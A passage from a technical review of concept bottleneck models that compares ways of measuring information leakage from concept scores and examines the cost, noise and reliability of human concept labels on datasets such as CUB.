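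Let Cᵢ be the true value of concept i, Ĉᵢ the model's score for it and Y the label. Espinosa Zarlenga writes the two forms of leakage as inequalities:

- **Task leakage:** I(Ĉᵢ;Y) > I(Cᵢ;Y). The score carries more information about the label than the true concept does.
- **Inter-concept leakage:** I(Ĉᵢ;Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ). The score carries more information about another concept j than the true concept i does.

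As with the AUC baseline for airplanes and sky, the right-hand sides allow for relationships that exist in the world.

Suppose a concept and a label are each present in half of all images and are independent of each other. A model gives the following scores to the four equally common combinations:

| True concept | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 1 | 0.9 |
| Present | 0 | 0.8 |
| Absent | 1 | 0.2 |
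| Absent | 0 | 0.1 |

Rounding the scores gives perfect concept accuracy. The true concept carries no information about the label, so I(C;Y) = 0. But each score occurs with only one label, so I(Ĉ;Y) = 1 bit. The task leakage is therefore 1 bit, the maximum for a binary label.

A label predictor that applies a single cut-off to this score is right at most 75% of the time, whereas one that can learn separate bands would always be right. Mutual information measures the information in a score, whether or not a particular label predictor can use it.

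### What a bottleneck without leakage cannot use

Let X be the image and C the full list of true concepts. If the image determines the concepts, the information it contains about the label splits into two parts:

I(Y;X) = I(Y;C) + I(Y;X|C)

The second part is the information the image adds about the label once every listed concept is known. If the concept scores carry no information about the label beyond C, the label predictor never receives this part, so neither more training data nor a better predictor can recover it. In the four-score example, if the image determines the label, the first part is 0 and the second is 1 bit, so a bottleneck without leakage could only predict the label at chance.

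For this reason, Espinosa Zarlenga defends some leakage when concepts are missing. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that ordinary training does nothing to prevent leakage. Training requires each score to contain enough information to predict its concept, but not to exclude any other information. A score could even encode the whole image and still meet the training objective.

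Almudévar and colleagues add a penalty on I(Ĉᵢ;X|Cᵢ), the information a score carries about the image beyond its own concept. For yes-or-no concepts, the penalty pulls the score towards 3 when the concept is present and towards −3 when it is absent, so images with the same concept value get similar scores.

They tested this on MPI3D, a set of pictures of simple objects, with the object's shape as the label. They left the object's horizontal position off the concept list and measured how much the model's internal values reduced uncertainty about that position, beyond the reduction from the true concepts alone.

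| Model | Uncertainty about position removed | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | 35.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary bottleneck | 28.1% | 99.9% |
| Weak penalty | 10.7% | 92.7% |
| Medium penalty | 6.7% | 46.0% |
| Strong penalty | 0.0% | 24.9% |

Two bottlenecks that pass on only yes-or-no concept values had a label accuracy of 24.2%, so the strong penalty left little information beyond the concepts. Almost all of the ordinary bottleneck's advantage over these models came from information that its concepts do not express.

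The effect was smaller on CUB, where the concepts came from 12 of the 27 groups of attributes. The strong penalty reduced the measured leakage about the omitted attributes from 3.8% to 2.4% and label accuracy from 77.6% to 73.5%. Concept accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 95.8%. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all the extra information is difficult when images vary a lot.

Ordinary bottlenecks also kept information that didn't help predict the label. On MPI3D, they removed 7.4% of the uncertainty about the object's vertical position, which was neither a listed concept nor relevant to the task. Neither inequality covers this kind of impurity.

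### Accuracy above the concept-based optimum

A simpler measure uses accuracy alone. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as

Λ = max(model's accuracy − best accuracy possible from the true concepts, 0)

One of their tasks uses Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of ten equally common kinds of clothing and accessories. Six concepts, such as "tops", connect directly to the classes. Because some classes share a concept, a predictor that knows only the true concepts can get at most one class per concept right, which limits its accuracy to 60%. An ordinary bottleneck reached 91.2%, so Λ was about 31 percentage points. Kalampalikis and colleagues also built a model that connects each class only to the concepts meant to determine it. Without a side channel, this model reached 57.1%, which is below the limit, so Λ was zero.

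A positive Λ is strong evidence of leakage if the estimate of the best possible accuracy is right. A Λ of zero is much weaker evidence of purity, because leaked information may only compensate for mistakes in the concepts. If the concept list is complete, the best possible accuracy is 100% and Λ is zero for every model. This is true of CUB, where a classifier given the true class-level concepts had 100% accuracy and the bottleneck had 73.8%.

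### The oracle impurity score

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues measure inter-concept leakage with a table they call the purity matrix. The entry in row i and column j is the AUC of a small neural network that predicts true concept j from the model's score for concept i. The off-diagonal entries therefore show how well each score predicts the other concepts. A second table, the oracle matrix, replaces the model's scores with the true concept labels.

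The oracle impurity score (OIS) measures the distance between the tables:

OIS = (2/k) · √(sum of the squared differences between matching entries)

where k is the number of concepts. An AUC between 0.5 and 1 can differ from another by at most 0.5. With k² entries, the square root is at most k/2, and the factor 2/k scales the result to between 0 and 1. The OIS is therefore twice the root-mean-square difference.

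Take two independent concepts. The true label of one predicts itself perfectly and says nothing about the other.

| | Predicting concept 1 | Predicting concept 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned score 1 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Learned score 2 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| True label 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| True label 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

The differences are −0.02, 0.20, 0.15 and −0.03, and their squares add up to 0.0638. The square root is 0.253 and 2/k is 1, so the OIS is about 0.25. Nearly all of it comes from the two off-diagonal entries.

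Squaring discards the sign of each difference, so the OIS also rises when a score predicts a concept worse than the true labels do, which mixes leakage with poor concept learning. Averaging over all pairs can also hide a severe problem in a few of them. With 112 concepts, a single entry off by the maximum of 0.5 would by itself produce an OIS of only 0.009.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested the score on artificial data with five mildly correlated concepts. In the pure version, they represented each concept by a random number between 0.95 and 1 if it was present and between 0 and 0.05 if it was absent. In the impure version, they divided each range into 16 bands, one for every combination of the other four concepts, so that all five concepts could be identified from any one number.

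The OIS was 0.047 for the pure scores and 0.226 for the impure ones. Three of four established measures of disentanglement, which check whether each internal value represents a separate property, gave almost identical results for the two versions. The fourth differed by half a percentage point.

These figures also show how much the OIS depends on its probe. The pure scores did not get an OIS of zero, and a perfect probe would have given the impure scores an OIS of about 0.75, since each impure score determined all the concepts. The probe apparently failed to learn most of the narrow bands, so a low OIS can mean that the probe missed the leakage.

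### The niche impurity score

Information about a concept can also be spread over several scores. The niche impurity score (NIS) is meant to detect this:

1. For a given concept, find all the scores whose correlation with it, ignoring the sign, is above a threshold. These scores form the concept's niche.
2. Mask the niche and predict the concept from the remaining scores with a small neural network.
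3. Average the resulting AUC over all concepts and over thresholds from 0 to 1.

A value near 0.5 means that scores outside the niches reveal nothing about the concepts. A value of 1 means that they reveal everything.

Unlike the OIS, the NIS does not subtract what the true labels would achieve. If the concepts themselves are correlated, perfectly pure scores outside a concept's niche can still help predict it. At very high thresholds, even the concept's own score may fall outside its niche. This helps explain why the pure artificial scores had an NIS of 0.66, not far below the 0.72 of the impure ones.

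Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues then compared several families of models and concluded that concept labels alone may not produce pure concepts. Jointly trained bottlenecks had the lowest impurity. Concept whitening also learns from labelled examples, but its OIS was at least as high as that of methods trained without concept labels. Passing on logits instead of probabilities made bottlenecks less pure, as did giving the concept encoder fewer units.

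They also trained a bottleneck on pictures of simple shapes whose background colour matched the class 75% of the time. On ordinary test pictures, it still predicted the concepts accurately but often got the label wrong, even though the concepts fully determined the label. Its OIS and NIS were higher than those of a model trained without the colours, which suggests that its concept scores also encoded the background.

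### Concepts-task and interconcept leakage

The OIS and NIS do not involve the label. In the four-score example there is only one concept, which the score predicts perfectly, so the OIS is zero even though the score reveals the label exactly. Parisini and colleagues therefore define a concepts-task leakage score (CTL):

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(Ĉᵢ;Y) − I(Cᵢ;Y)] / H(Y))

This is 1 in the four-score example. The model's CTL is the average over its concepts. Setting negative values to zero keeps a poorly learned concept from cancelling out leakage in another.

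Their interconcept leakage score (ICL) compares each pair of learned scores with the corresponding pair of true concepts:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(Ĉᵢ;Ĉⱼ)/√(H(Ĉᵢ)H(Ĉⱼ)) − I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ)/√(H(Cᵢ)H(Cⱼ)))

The model's ICL is the average over all pairs. Dividing by the entropies is meant to keep ICL between 0 and 1. This works for values from a fixed list, but the entropy of a continuous score depends on its scale and can be negative. ICL values therefore also depend on how that entropy is estimated.

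Parisini and colleagues estimate mutual information from nearest neighbours. For each test image, the method finds the distance to the third-nearest image, measured on both quantities together, and then counts how many images lie within that distance on each quantity alone. If the two quantities are unrelated, many images will be close on one but not on the other, so low counts indicate high mutual information. The method needs no trained probe, which removes one source of random variation.

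They count one model as leakier than another if both of its scores are clearly higher, or if one is clearly higher and the other is about the same. If one score is clearly higher and the other clearly lower, the rule does not rank the two models.

Parisini and colleagues tested the scores by comparing them with the accuracy gap described earlier, which is how much less accurate a model is, when given the true concept values, than a label predictor trained on those values. In three pairs of models with nearly equal accuracy but different gaps, CTL and ICL identified the leakier model each time. The OIS varied too much between repeated evaluations to distinguish the models in each pair.

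CTL and ICL were also close to zero for hard bottlenecks, but the OIS was about as high for them as for some leaky soft models. Parisini and colleagues treat hard bottlenecks as free of leakage by construction. This is a reasonable approximation, but a rounded concept can still contain some information about the label if the encoder makes more mistakes on some classes than on others.

The next table shows how strongly each score correlated with the accuracy gap among models with different encodings and different weights on concept supervision.

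| Dataset | CTL | ICL | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-number task, weakly correlated concepts | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Three-number task, strongly correlated concepts | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| dSprites, independent concepts | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| dSprites, correlated concepts | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 3dshapes, independent concepts | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 3dshapes, correlated concepts | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
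| CUB | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Skin lesions | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

The first task is a version of the one with x, y and z, and dSprites and 3dshapes contain pictures of simple shapes. CTL predicted the gap better than the OIS on all eight datasets. Parisini and colleagues say ICL did too, but the OIS had a slightly higher correlation than ICL on three of the datasets. The test favored CTL because the gap is about label accuracy, which the OIS was not designed to predict. On the skin lesions, even CTL explained only about a quarter of the variation between models.

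The NIS did worse because it was high for hard bottlenecks and, in the three matched pairs, tended to be lower for the leakier model.

### Four causes of leakage

Parisini and colleagues used CTL and ICL to study what makes bottlenecks leak, and identified four main causes:

- **Too little concept supervision.** Leakage fell as λ, the weight on concept errors, rose, but it levelled off above zero and sometimes increased again at very high values.
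- **An encoding with too much room.** A yes-or-no concept needs only two values, but a probability or a logit can take many. Logit models had a higher minimum leakage than models that pass on probabilities, and raising λ helped them less.
- **Missing concepts.** Removing concepts that the label depends on increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.
- **A label predictor that is too simple.** If a linear predictor cannot compute the label from the concepts, as with XOR, training can store the missing combinations in the concept scores. This increased leakage in 7 of 9 comparisons.

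The last two causes are easy to confuse, since both reduce accuracy on the true concepts and increase leakage. Parisini and colleagues recommend training a linear predictor on the true concepts, then more flexible ones, before building a bottleneck. If a more flexible predictor does much better, the linear one was too simple. If no predictor does well, the concept list is probably incomplete, and they consider the task unsuitable for a concept-based model unless more concept labels become available.

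### The case against concept embeddings

Concept embedding models (CEMs) have even more room for extra information. They represent each concept by a vector, and training compares only the concept's predicted probability with the true label, leaving the rest of the vector's contents unchecked.

Parisini and colleagues found that a CEM's label accuracy rose with the information its vectors carried about the label, but not with its concept accuracy. Increasing λ made each vector better at predicting its own concept, but also better at predicting the other concepts. The CTL and ICL of the predicted probabilities fell at the same time, so checking only the probabilities would suggest that the leakage was disappearing. They argue from these results that CEMs favour accuracy over interpretability.

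They also describe "alignment leakage". Because training includes simulated interventions, a CEM can learn to put more information about the label into whichever of a concept's two vectors matches the true state. Correcting a concept then selects the more informative vector, which gives the label predictor extra information about the label. On two of the five datasets, the matching vectors carried more of this information. A CEM can therefore respond well to corrections and still leak, so the accuracy gap used to test CTL and ICL is not a reliable measure of leakage in these models.

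The evidence on other concepts is less direct. The bias in estimates of mutual information depends on the number of dimensions, so Parisini and colleagues could not subtract the information in a single true label from that in a 16-number vector. They compared CEMs with each other instead. Some of the increase may be legitimate, because when concepts are correlated, a vector that represents its own concept better should also predict the others better. This explanation does not apply to the datasets with independent concepts.

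### Measuring leakage given all the concepts

CTL examines one concept at a time. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, instead ask what all the scores together reveal about the label to someone who already knows all the true concepts:

I(Y;Ĉ|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|Ĉ,C)

They train one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true concepts and the learned scores. Each classifier's average log loss on test data estimates one of the two entropies, and the difference is the leakage. In the four-score example, the first classifier does no better than chance and the second is always right, so the leakage is again 1 bit.

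For a single concept, this agrees with task leakage whenever the score determines the true concept, because then

I(Ĉ;Y) = I(C;Y) + I(Ĉ;Y|C)

The two measures can differ when the encoder makes mistakes. Suppose there are four equally common classes, one for each combination of stripes and spots, and "striped" is the only listed concept. If the "striped" score actually records spots, it carries 1 bit of information about the class, just as the true concept does. CTL is therefore zero, but the conditional measure is 1 bit. Poor concept accuracy would reveal this error, but smaller errors could be harder to notice and still make CTL underestimate leakage.

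Makonnen and colleagues tested their measure on artificial data with 30 levels of planted leakage. The estimates generally rose and fell with the planted amount. XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, gave the most reliable estimates. Estimates from a small neural network were more variable, and random forests often gave negative values. True mutual information cannot be negative, but an estimate can be if the classifier with more inputs predicts worse. In a preliminary test on trained soft bottlenecks, leakage fell as λ rose, in line with the results of Parisini and colleagues. This test also used artificial data, so the measure's accuracy on photographs is unknown.

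### Training models to leak less

*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) turns CTL, a leakage measure, into a training loss. It replaces the usual estimates with differentiable ones and squares the difference in mutual information instead of setting negative values to zero. The loss therefore penalizes scores that carry either too much or too little information about the label.

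*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* adds a more general penalty to six kinds of bottleneck. The objective to maximise is

I(Z;C) + I(C;Y) − β·I(X;C)

where Z is a hidden layer before the concepts, C stands for the learned concepts, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The first two terms reward concepts that reflect the hidden layer and predict the label. The third penalises information about the image. It also penalises information that the concepts should contain, whereas the penalty of Almudévar and colleagues applies only to information beyond the true concept.

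The label accuracy of a soft, jointly trained bottleneck rose from 70.8% to 72.7% on CUB with one version of the penalty. With the other version, it rose from 79.7% to 86.0% on aPY, another set of photographs with attribute labels. Results were mixed on AwA2, a set of animal photographs, where the accuracy of a hard, independently trained bottleneck fell from 83.6% to 82.3% with one version and to 83.4% with the other.

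The reported OIS also fell for every kind of bottleneck on CUB, from 0.047 to 0.020 for the soft joint model. But that model's original results, an OIS of 4.69% ± 0.43 and an NIS of 66.25% ± 2.31, exactly match the figures that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues had published for their pure artificial scores. Two different experiments are very unlikely to produce the same four numbers, so the size of this improvement is doubtful until someone repeats the measurement.

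The reason for the improvement is also uncertain. The penalty is meant to remove information about the image, yet the penalised bottlenecks retained more of it than the ordinary ones. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* suggests that ordinary training discards useful information too, and that the new objective is more selective.

### Why the scores disagree

Almudévar and colleagues judged the OIS more favourably than Parisini and colleagues did. They ranked models by OIS and by how much information the models' internal values contained about properties missing from the concept list. On CUB, the rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.89, compared with the 0.44 that Parisini and colleagues found between the OIS and their accuracy gap.

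Almudévar and colleagues measured what information was present, while the accuracy gap reflects what the label predictor used. Their comparison also covered at most nine models, including three versions of their own method trained to remove extra information. A measure could therefore correlate highly largely by separating those three from the rest.

The disagreement is sharper for energy-based concept bottleneck models, which score how well an image, a set of concepts and a label fit together. In *Measuring What Matters*, such a model had a CTL of 0.0017, compared with 0.0523 for an ordinary bottleneck and 0.0982 for a CEM. The score was low because the model predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. On Shapes3D, Almudévar and colleagues found that the internal values of an energy-based model revealed as much about the omitted properties as those of a black box. Both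 results can be correct, because CTL covered only the predicted concepts. A low CTL does not make a model interpretable if the model doesn't use those concepts to predict the label.

Measures that use all the concepts together can miss leakage on CUB. Its class-level attributes almost completely identify the species, so H(Y|C) is close to zero. The conditional measure of Makonnen and colleagues must then also be close to zero, even if every score encodes the species. CTL can still detect this leakage, because a yes-or-no attribute contains at most 1 of the about 7.6 bits needed to identify the species, and CTL treats a score that contains more as leaking. However, some of the extra information may concern only other listed attributes, and the conditional measure would not count that as leakage.

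The scores can take a lot of computation. For 112 concepts, the OIS requires training more than 12,000 small networks for the learned scores alone, and the ICL requires estimates for 6,216 pairs of concepts. Both also need repeated runs to show how uncertain the results are.

All of these scores also need concept labels for the test images, and are computed as if those labels were correct. If annotators often miss a curved beak, their labels contain less information about the species than the beak does. An encoder that recognises the beak more reliably than the annotators would then have I(Ĉᵢ;Y) > I(Cᵢ;Y) and would count as leaky, even if it used only the beak.

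## What human concept labels cost and how reliable they are

Researchers use concept labels to train and evaluate a bottleneck's encoder, so errors in the labels affect both the model and its evaluation. People also have to label each property separately, and the number of judgements grows quickly.

### Counting the judgements

CUB has 312 yes-or-no attributes for each of its 11,788 photographs, or about 3.7 million values. Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011), in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, sorted the attributes into 28 groups, such as belly colour with its 15 options, so that one answer could fill in many values. Workers therefore answered only 28 questions per photograph, or about 330,000 in total.

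In 2009, Kumar and colleagues paid less than $5,000 for 125,000 confirmed face-attribute labels, or at most 4 cents each. At that rate, 330,000 answers would cost about $13,000, and 3.7 million separate yes-or-no questions would cost about $147,000.

Expert labels are scarcer. Ten concepts on 36,369 knee X-rays make about 364,000 grades. This is an upper limit, because Koh and colleagues marked many concepts as absent where no reader had assessed them. Two readers graded joint space narrowing, and only one graded the other concepts. Koh and colleagues don't report fees or reading times, but at ten seconds each, 364,000 grades would take a specialist about 1,000 hours.

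Whether concept labels are expensive depends on what it would cost to collect more images instead. Koh and colleagues point out that a doctor who already has to examine an image can add concept grades with little extra work, while a new training image may require an invasive or expensive procedure. In their results, the sequential bottleneck matched the black box with about a quarter of the 25,049 X-rays available for training and validation. It therefore needed about 63,000 concept grades on 6,300 X-rays and saved about 18,800 further X-rays, which is roughly three to four grades for each X-ray saved. On CUB there was no comparable saving, and the joint bottleneck was only slightly ahead of the black box when there were few training images.

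### How crowd workers labelled CUB

Wah and colleagues took the attribute vocabulary from an online bird identification tool and hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to label the photographs. Five workers marked the position of each body part in each photograph, and the dataset records the median. The attribute labels for each photograph came from only one worker, who was not a bird expert. That worker also rated the certainty of each answer from 1 (not visible) to 4 (definite). Wah and colleagues warn that attributes and part positions are more prone to error and subjective judgement than species labels.

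Koh and colleagues note that some workers describe a species' belly as red and others as rufous, a reddish brown. To reduce such noise, they pooled the answers for each species by majority vote. For example, if more than half of the crow photographs have the label "black wing", every crow gets it. They then kept only the 112 of 312 attributes that at least 10 species have after the vote.

Voting is very effective against careless mistakes. A species has about 59 photographs on average. If an attribute were the same in all of them and each worker were right 80% of the time, independently of the others, the majority would be wrong less than once in a million votes. But voting cannot correct a confusion that many workers share. If 45% of workers chose "red" and 45% chose "rufous", neither would reach a majority, and the species would be labelled with neither colour. Voting also erases real differences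 between males and females or between young and adult birds, as Koh and colleagues acknowledge.

The 1.3 million pooled labels contain much less information than their number suggests. Every photograph of a species gets the same list, so only 112 concepts × 200 species = 22,400 values can differ, and someone with a good field guide could fill them in without looking at the photographs.

### How well the two sets of labels agree

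Saralajew and colleagues compared the class-level labels with the workers' original answers for the same 112 attributes. The two agree on about 82% of image-concept pairs. Keeping only answers that workers rated as definite raises agreement to about 84% and discards about 45% of the pairs, so hesitant guesses don't explain most of the disagreement.

Saralajew and colleagues identify three reasons a label may not match its image. A branch may hide a bird's legs, but the class-level label still lists their colour. Birds of one species vary by sex and plumage, and the vote keeps only the most common appearance. Workers also make mistakes, such as describing a bird's tail when only its head is in view.

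In 64% to 65% of the disagreements, the worker marked an attribute as present but the class-level label lists it as absent. Hidden parts should mostly produce the opposite pattern. Variation within species, worker error and split votes therefore probably explain more of the mismatch than hidden parts do, although Saralajew and colleagues also found lower agreement for parts that are often hidden.

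The 82% agreement is also weaker than it sounds, because most birds lack most attributes. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) report in *Concepts Worth Having* that 20% of CUB concept values are "present", so a list that marked everything absent would match the class-level labels about 80% of the time. The class-level label is "present" in 36% of the disagreements, or about 6% of all pairs (0.18 × 0.36). Workers therefore confirmed only about two-thirds of the attributes that the class-level labels mark as present. Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.5.

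### Recognising the species and looking up its list

With class-level labels, an encoder that recognises the species can get all 112 concepts right without examining any of them. The weights between a layer that separates species and the concept scores can store the concept values for each species.

Suppose an encoder recognises 80% of birds and confuses the rest with species that differ in 15 of the 112 attributes. Its concept accuracy is then

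0.80 + 0.20 × (97/112) = 0.973

or about 97%. The joint bottleneck of Koh and colleagues had almost the same pair of figures, 80% for species and 97% for concepts. This does not prove that it worked by look-up, but its accuracy cannot rule that out.

Saralajew and colleagues argue that an encoder relying on visible evidence alone would match the class-level labels on about 82% of pairs, so scores well above that must come from cues to the species. The argument is not conclusive, because some of the remaining 18% is worker error, which a better encoder could avoid. But scores above 95% are hard to explain this way, because an encoder cannot detect features that are hidden in the image, such as a bird's leg.

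Training on per-image labels removes the shortcut but brings back the noise. In the same study, an ordinary bottleneck had a concept accuracy of 95% and an average concept AUC of 0.89 with class-level labels. With per-image labels for the same attributes, its accuracy was 80% and its average AUC was 0.64.

### Adding errors on purpose

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested how sensitive bottlenecks are to wrong labels. They flipped each training label for a concept, from present to absent or the reverse, with a fixed probability. The table gives accuracies on CUB and on AwA2, the set of animal photographs.

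| Concept labels flipped | CUB: concepts | CUB: species | CUB: species, all concepts corrected | AwA2: concepts | AwA2: animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% | 78.5% | 86.5% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.4% | 95.7% | 78.1% | 82.3% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% | 75.3% | 41.9% |

Flipping 10% of the labels lowered species accuracy on CUB by 16.6 points. Corrupting the concept labels alone lowered accuracy nearly as much as corrupting both the concept and species labels. Errors in the species labels mattered much less.

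Most attributes are rare, which helps explain this sensitivity. If 20% of photographs show an attribute and 10% of the labels are flipped, 18% of photographs have a correct "present" label and 8% have a false one, so almost a third of the "present" labels are wrong. With 20% flipped, half of the "present" labels are wrong, and with 40% flipped, nearly three-quarters are.

Park and colleagues found that the errors were concentrated in about 23% of the concepts. With 40% of labels flipped, accuracy was 39.6% for this group and 98.6% for the others. They suggest that the vulnerable concepts are more ambiguous. A simpler explanation that would also fit the figures is that the encoder has learned to answer "absent" almost everywhere. That answer is wrong only for the concepts that are present, about a fifth of the total, so it would score about 80% on CUB. A concept accuracy of 85.4% is therefore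 only about five points better than always answering "absent".

Correcting the concepts afterwards does not fully repair a model trained on noisy labels. A model trained with 40% of labels flipped classified 53.1% of birds correctly when given every true concept value, while the model trained on clean labels classified 74.3% correctly without any corrections. The label predictor had therefore also learned the wrong weights. For Le Conte's sparrow, "grey back" was among the most influential attributes after clean training but had almost no weight after training with 40% noise. Models trained on noisy labels also lost more accuracy when Park and colleagues inserted wrong corrections.

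They tried two remedies. Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for weights w at which the training loss stays low even after a small change ε:

minimise over w: max loss(w + ε), for all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

On CUB, it raised species accuracy from 50.4% to 54.2% with 20% noise and from 4.0% to 5.0% with 40% noise. But it raised accuracy from 74.3% to 79.0% with no added noise, so much of the benefit may come from better training in general. The other remedy is to correct the concepts the model is least certain about. With 20% noise and ordinary training, correcting five of these concepts raised accuracy to 71.2%, while correcting five random ones raised it to 56.2%. With 40% noise, correcting ten of the least certain concepts raised accuracy only to 10.7%.

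Random flips probably lower accuracy more than real disagreement does, because the workers' answers describe the actual photograph, at least in part. The workers' labels differ from the class-level ones on about 18% of pairs, close to the 20% condition. When Saralajew and colleagues switched an ordinary bottleneck from class-level to per-image labels, its species accuracy fell from 72.6% to 58.2%, a loss of 14 points compared with 24 for random flips. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different networks.

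### Treating a label as the better of two answers

Training can add errors even to perfect labels. Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, note that encoders usually learn from randomly cropped images, and a crop can cut off the beak while the label still describes it. Their method assumes only that the recorded label is better than the model's own guess, not that it is correct. It adapts preference optimisation, which developers use to train language models on comparisons between answers:

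1. The encoder predicts a probability for each concept and draws "present" or "absent" at random according to it.
2. If the draw matches the recorded label, the concept causes no update.
3. If the draw differs, training raises the probability of the recorded label.

Let p be the probability that the encoder gives to the recorded label. The standard loss pushes the score towards that label with a strength proportional to 1 − p. The new loss applies the same push only when the draw differs from that label, which happens with probability 1 − p, so the average push is proportional to (1 − p)².

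Penaloza and colleagues prove that wrong labels disturb the gradient less under the new loss. The proof explains little, so the case for the method depends on its experimental results. The new loss shrinks every label's contribution to the gradient, including the useful ones. For a correct label with p = 0.9, the contribution falls from 0.1 to 0.01. For a wrong label with p = 0.1, it falls only from 0.9 to 0.81, so the wrong label gains influence relative to the correct one.

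The most realistic test varied the error rate with the CUB workers' certainty, flipping 10% of labels with the highest certainty rating, 20% at the next level, and so on up to 40%. The table gives species accuracy, with concept AUC in brackets.

| Model | No added errors | Errors by certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Joint bottleneck, standard loss | 75.3% (0.937) | 73.3% (0.876) |
| Joint bottleneck, preference loss | 80.0% (0.952) | 79.3% (0.913) |
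| CEM, standard loss | 80.0% (0.946) | 70.4% (0.831) |
| CEM, preference loss | 80.7% (0.931) | 75.7% (0.846) |

The preference loss improved accuracy in all four comparisons, but it did not always improve the concepts. The CEM's concept AUC fell slightly when there were no added errors. With random flips, bottlenecks trained this way still responded well to corrections on CUB and CelebA until the error rate reached about 40%.

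The standard bottleneck lost only 2 points here, far less than in Park and colleagues' experiments, possibly because Penaloza and colleagues trained both parts jointly with correct species labels. This could keep the scores useful for identifying the species even as they became worse at measuring the attributes. The drop in concept AUC from 0.937 to 0.876 fits this explanation. If it is right, leakage accounts for some of the apparent robustness to bad labels.

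### Spreading a few labels over many images

One way to reduce labelling is to reuse a separate set of concept images. Concept whitening used objects cropped from MS COCO, and Koh and colleagues mention bottlenecks that also learn concepts from auxiliary datasets. The same labels can then serve several tasks, but the encoder has to recognise each concept in images that may look quite different from the labelled examples.

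Semi-supervised learning instead uses concept labels for a small part of the training set and estimates the rest. *Semi-supervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives every training image a class label but only some images concept labels. For each image without concept labels, the method finds the concept-labelled images with the most similar features and averages their concept values, giving more similar images more weight. It makes a second estimate by comparing each concept's vector with every region of the image, then trains the model to make the two estimates agree.

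The table gives accuracies for CUB and for a set of skin lesion images with clinical concepts. The last row is for a concept embedding model trained with all the labels.

| Images with concept labels | CUB: concepts | CUB: species | Skin: concepts | Skin: diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per class | 89.0% | 66.7% | 66.6% | 66.8% |
| 5% | 90.0% | 67.4% | 71.0% | 68.8% |
| 10% | 90.9% | 67.7% | 73.7% | 70.1% |
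| 20% | 92.1% | 70.1% | 76.5% | 74.6% |
| All (CEM) | 96.4% | 79.8% | 77.2% | 75.9% |

In the skin experiment, labelling 85 images, 17 for each of five diagnoses, came within about a percentage point of full labelling on both measures. Removing the estimate that compares concepts with image regions lowered concept accuracy at the 10% budget from 73.7% to 56.1%, while removing the estimate from similar images lowered it only to 70.1%.

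CUB is a poor test of label scarcity if the labels are class-level, as they are in most bottleneck research. One labelled photograph per species then contains all 22,400 distinct values. Since the species of every training image is known, anyone could copy each species' values to its other photographs and complete the set without any more labelling. The seven-point gap in concept accuracy between the first and last rows would then come from the method's predictions rather than missing information.

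### Combining machine features with 340 labelled images

Labels generated entirely by other models cost the least, but *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* reports that they can differ considerably from expert labels. Debole and colleagues combine concept labels from people with a large pretrained model, whose internal features they use to judge which images are similar. One version uses CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, and another uses DINOv3, which learned from images alone.

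A Gaussian process, a statistical method for predicting from similar examples, then estimates each concept. The similarity of images a and b is

K(a, b) = α² · exp(−‖z_a − z_b‖² / 2ρ²)

where z_a and z_b are their features, ρ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance, and α sets the overall scale. A new image gets a prediction close to the labels of similar images. If no labelled image is similar, the prediction comes with high uncertainty. A linear label predictor then learns from these estimates for the whole training set.

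The experiments began with 40 labelled images and added 60 in each of five rounds, for a total of 340. On CUB, which has 112 concepts per image, this meant at most about 38,000 concept values, instead of about 540,000 for the 4,800 training images. The table gives F1 scores for labels and concepts. The "separation" columns give a disentanglement score, which is 1 when each learned concept predicts only one true concept and 0 when it predicts all of them equally.

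| Model | CUB: label | CUB: concepts | CUB: separation | CelebA: label | CelebA: concepts | CelebA: separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck, all images labelled | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary bottleneck, 340 images | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Machine labels only (VLG-CBM) | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| CLIP features, 340 images | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
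| DINOv3 features, 340 images | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.43 |

With the same 340 images, the combined method predicted concepts much better than an ordinary bottleneck. On CUB, the DINOv3 version also beat the bottleneck with full labels. Much of the improvement comes from the pretrained features, since linear probes on DINOv3 features did as well as the Gaussian process on CelebA and on skin lesions. On CUB, the method may also benefit from recognizing species. A random draw of 340 training images would include about 165 of the 200 species, so features that group birds by species could let the method apply each species' attributes to other photographs of that species.

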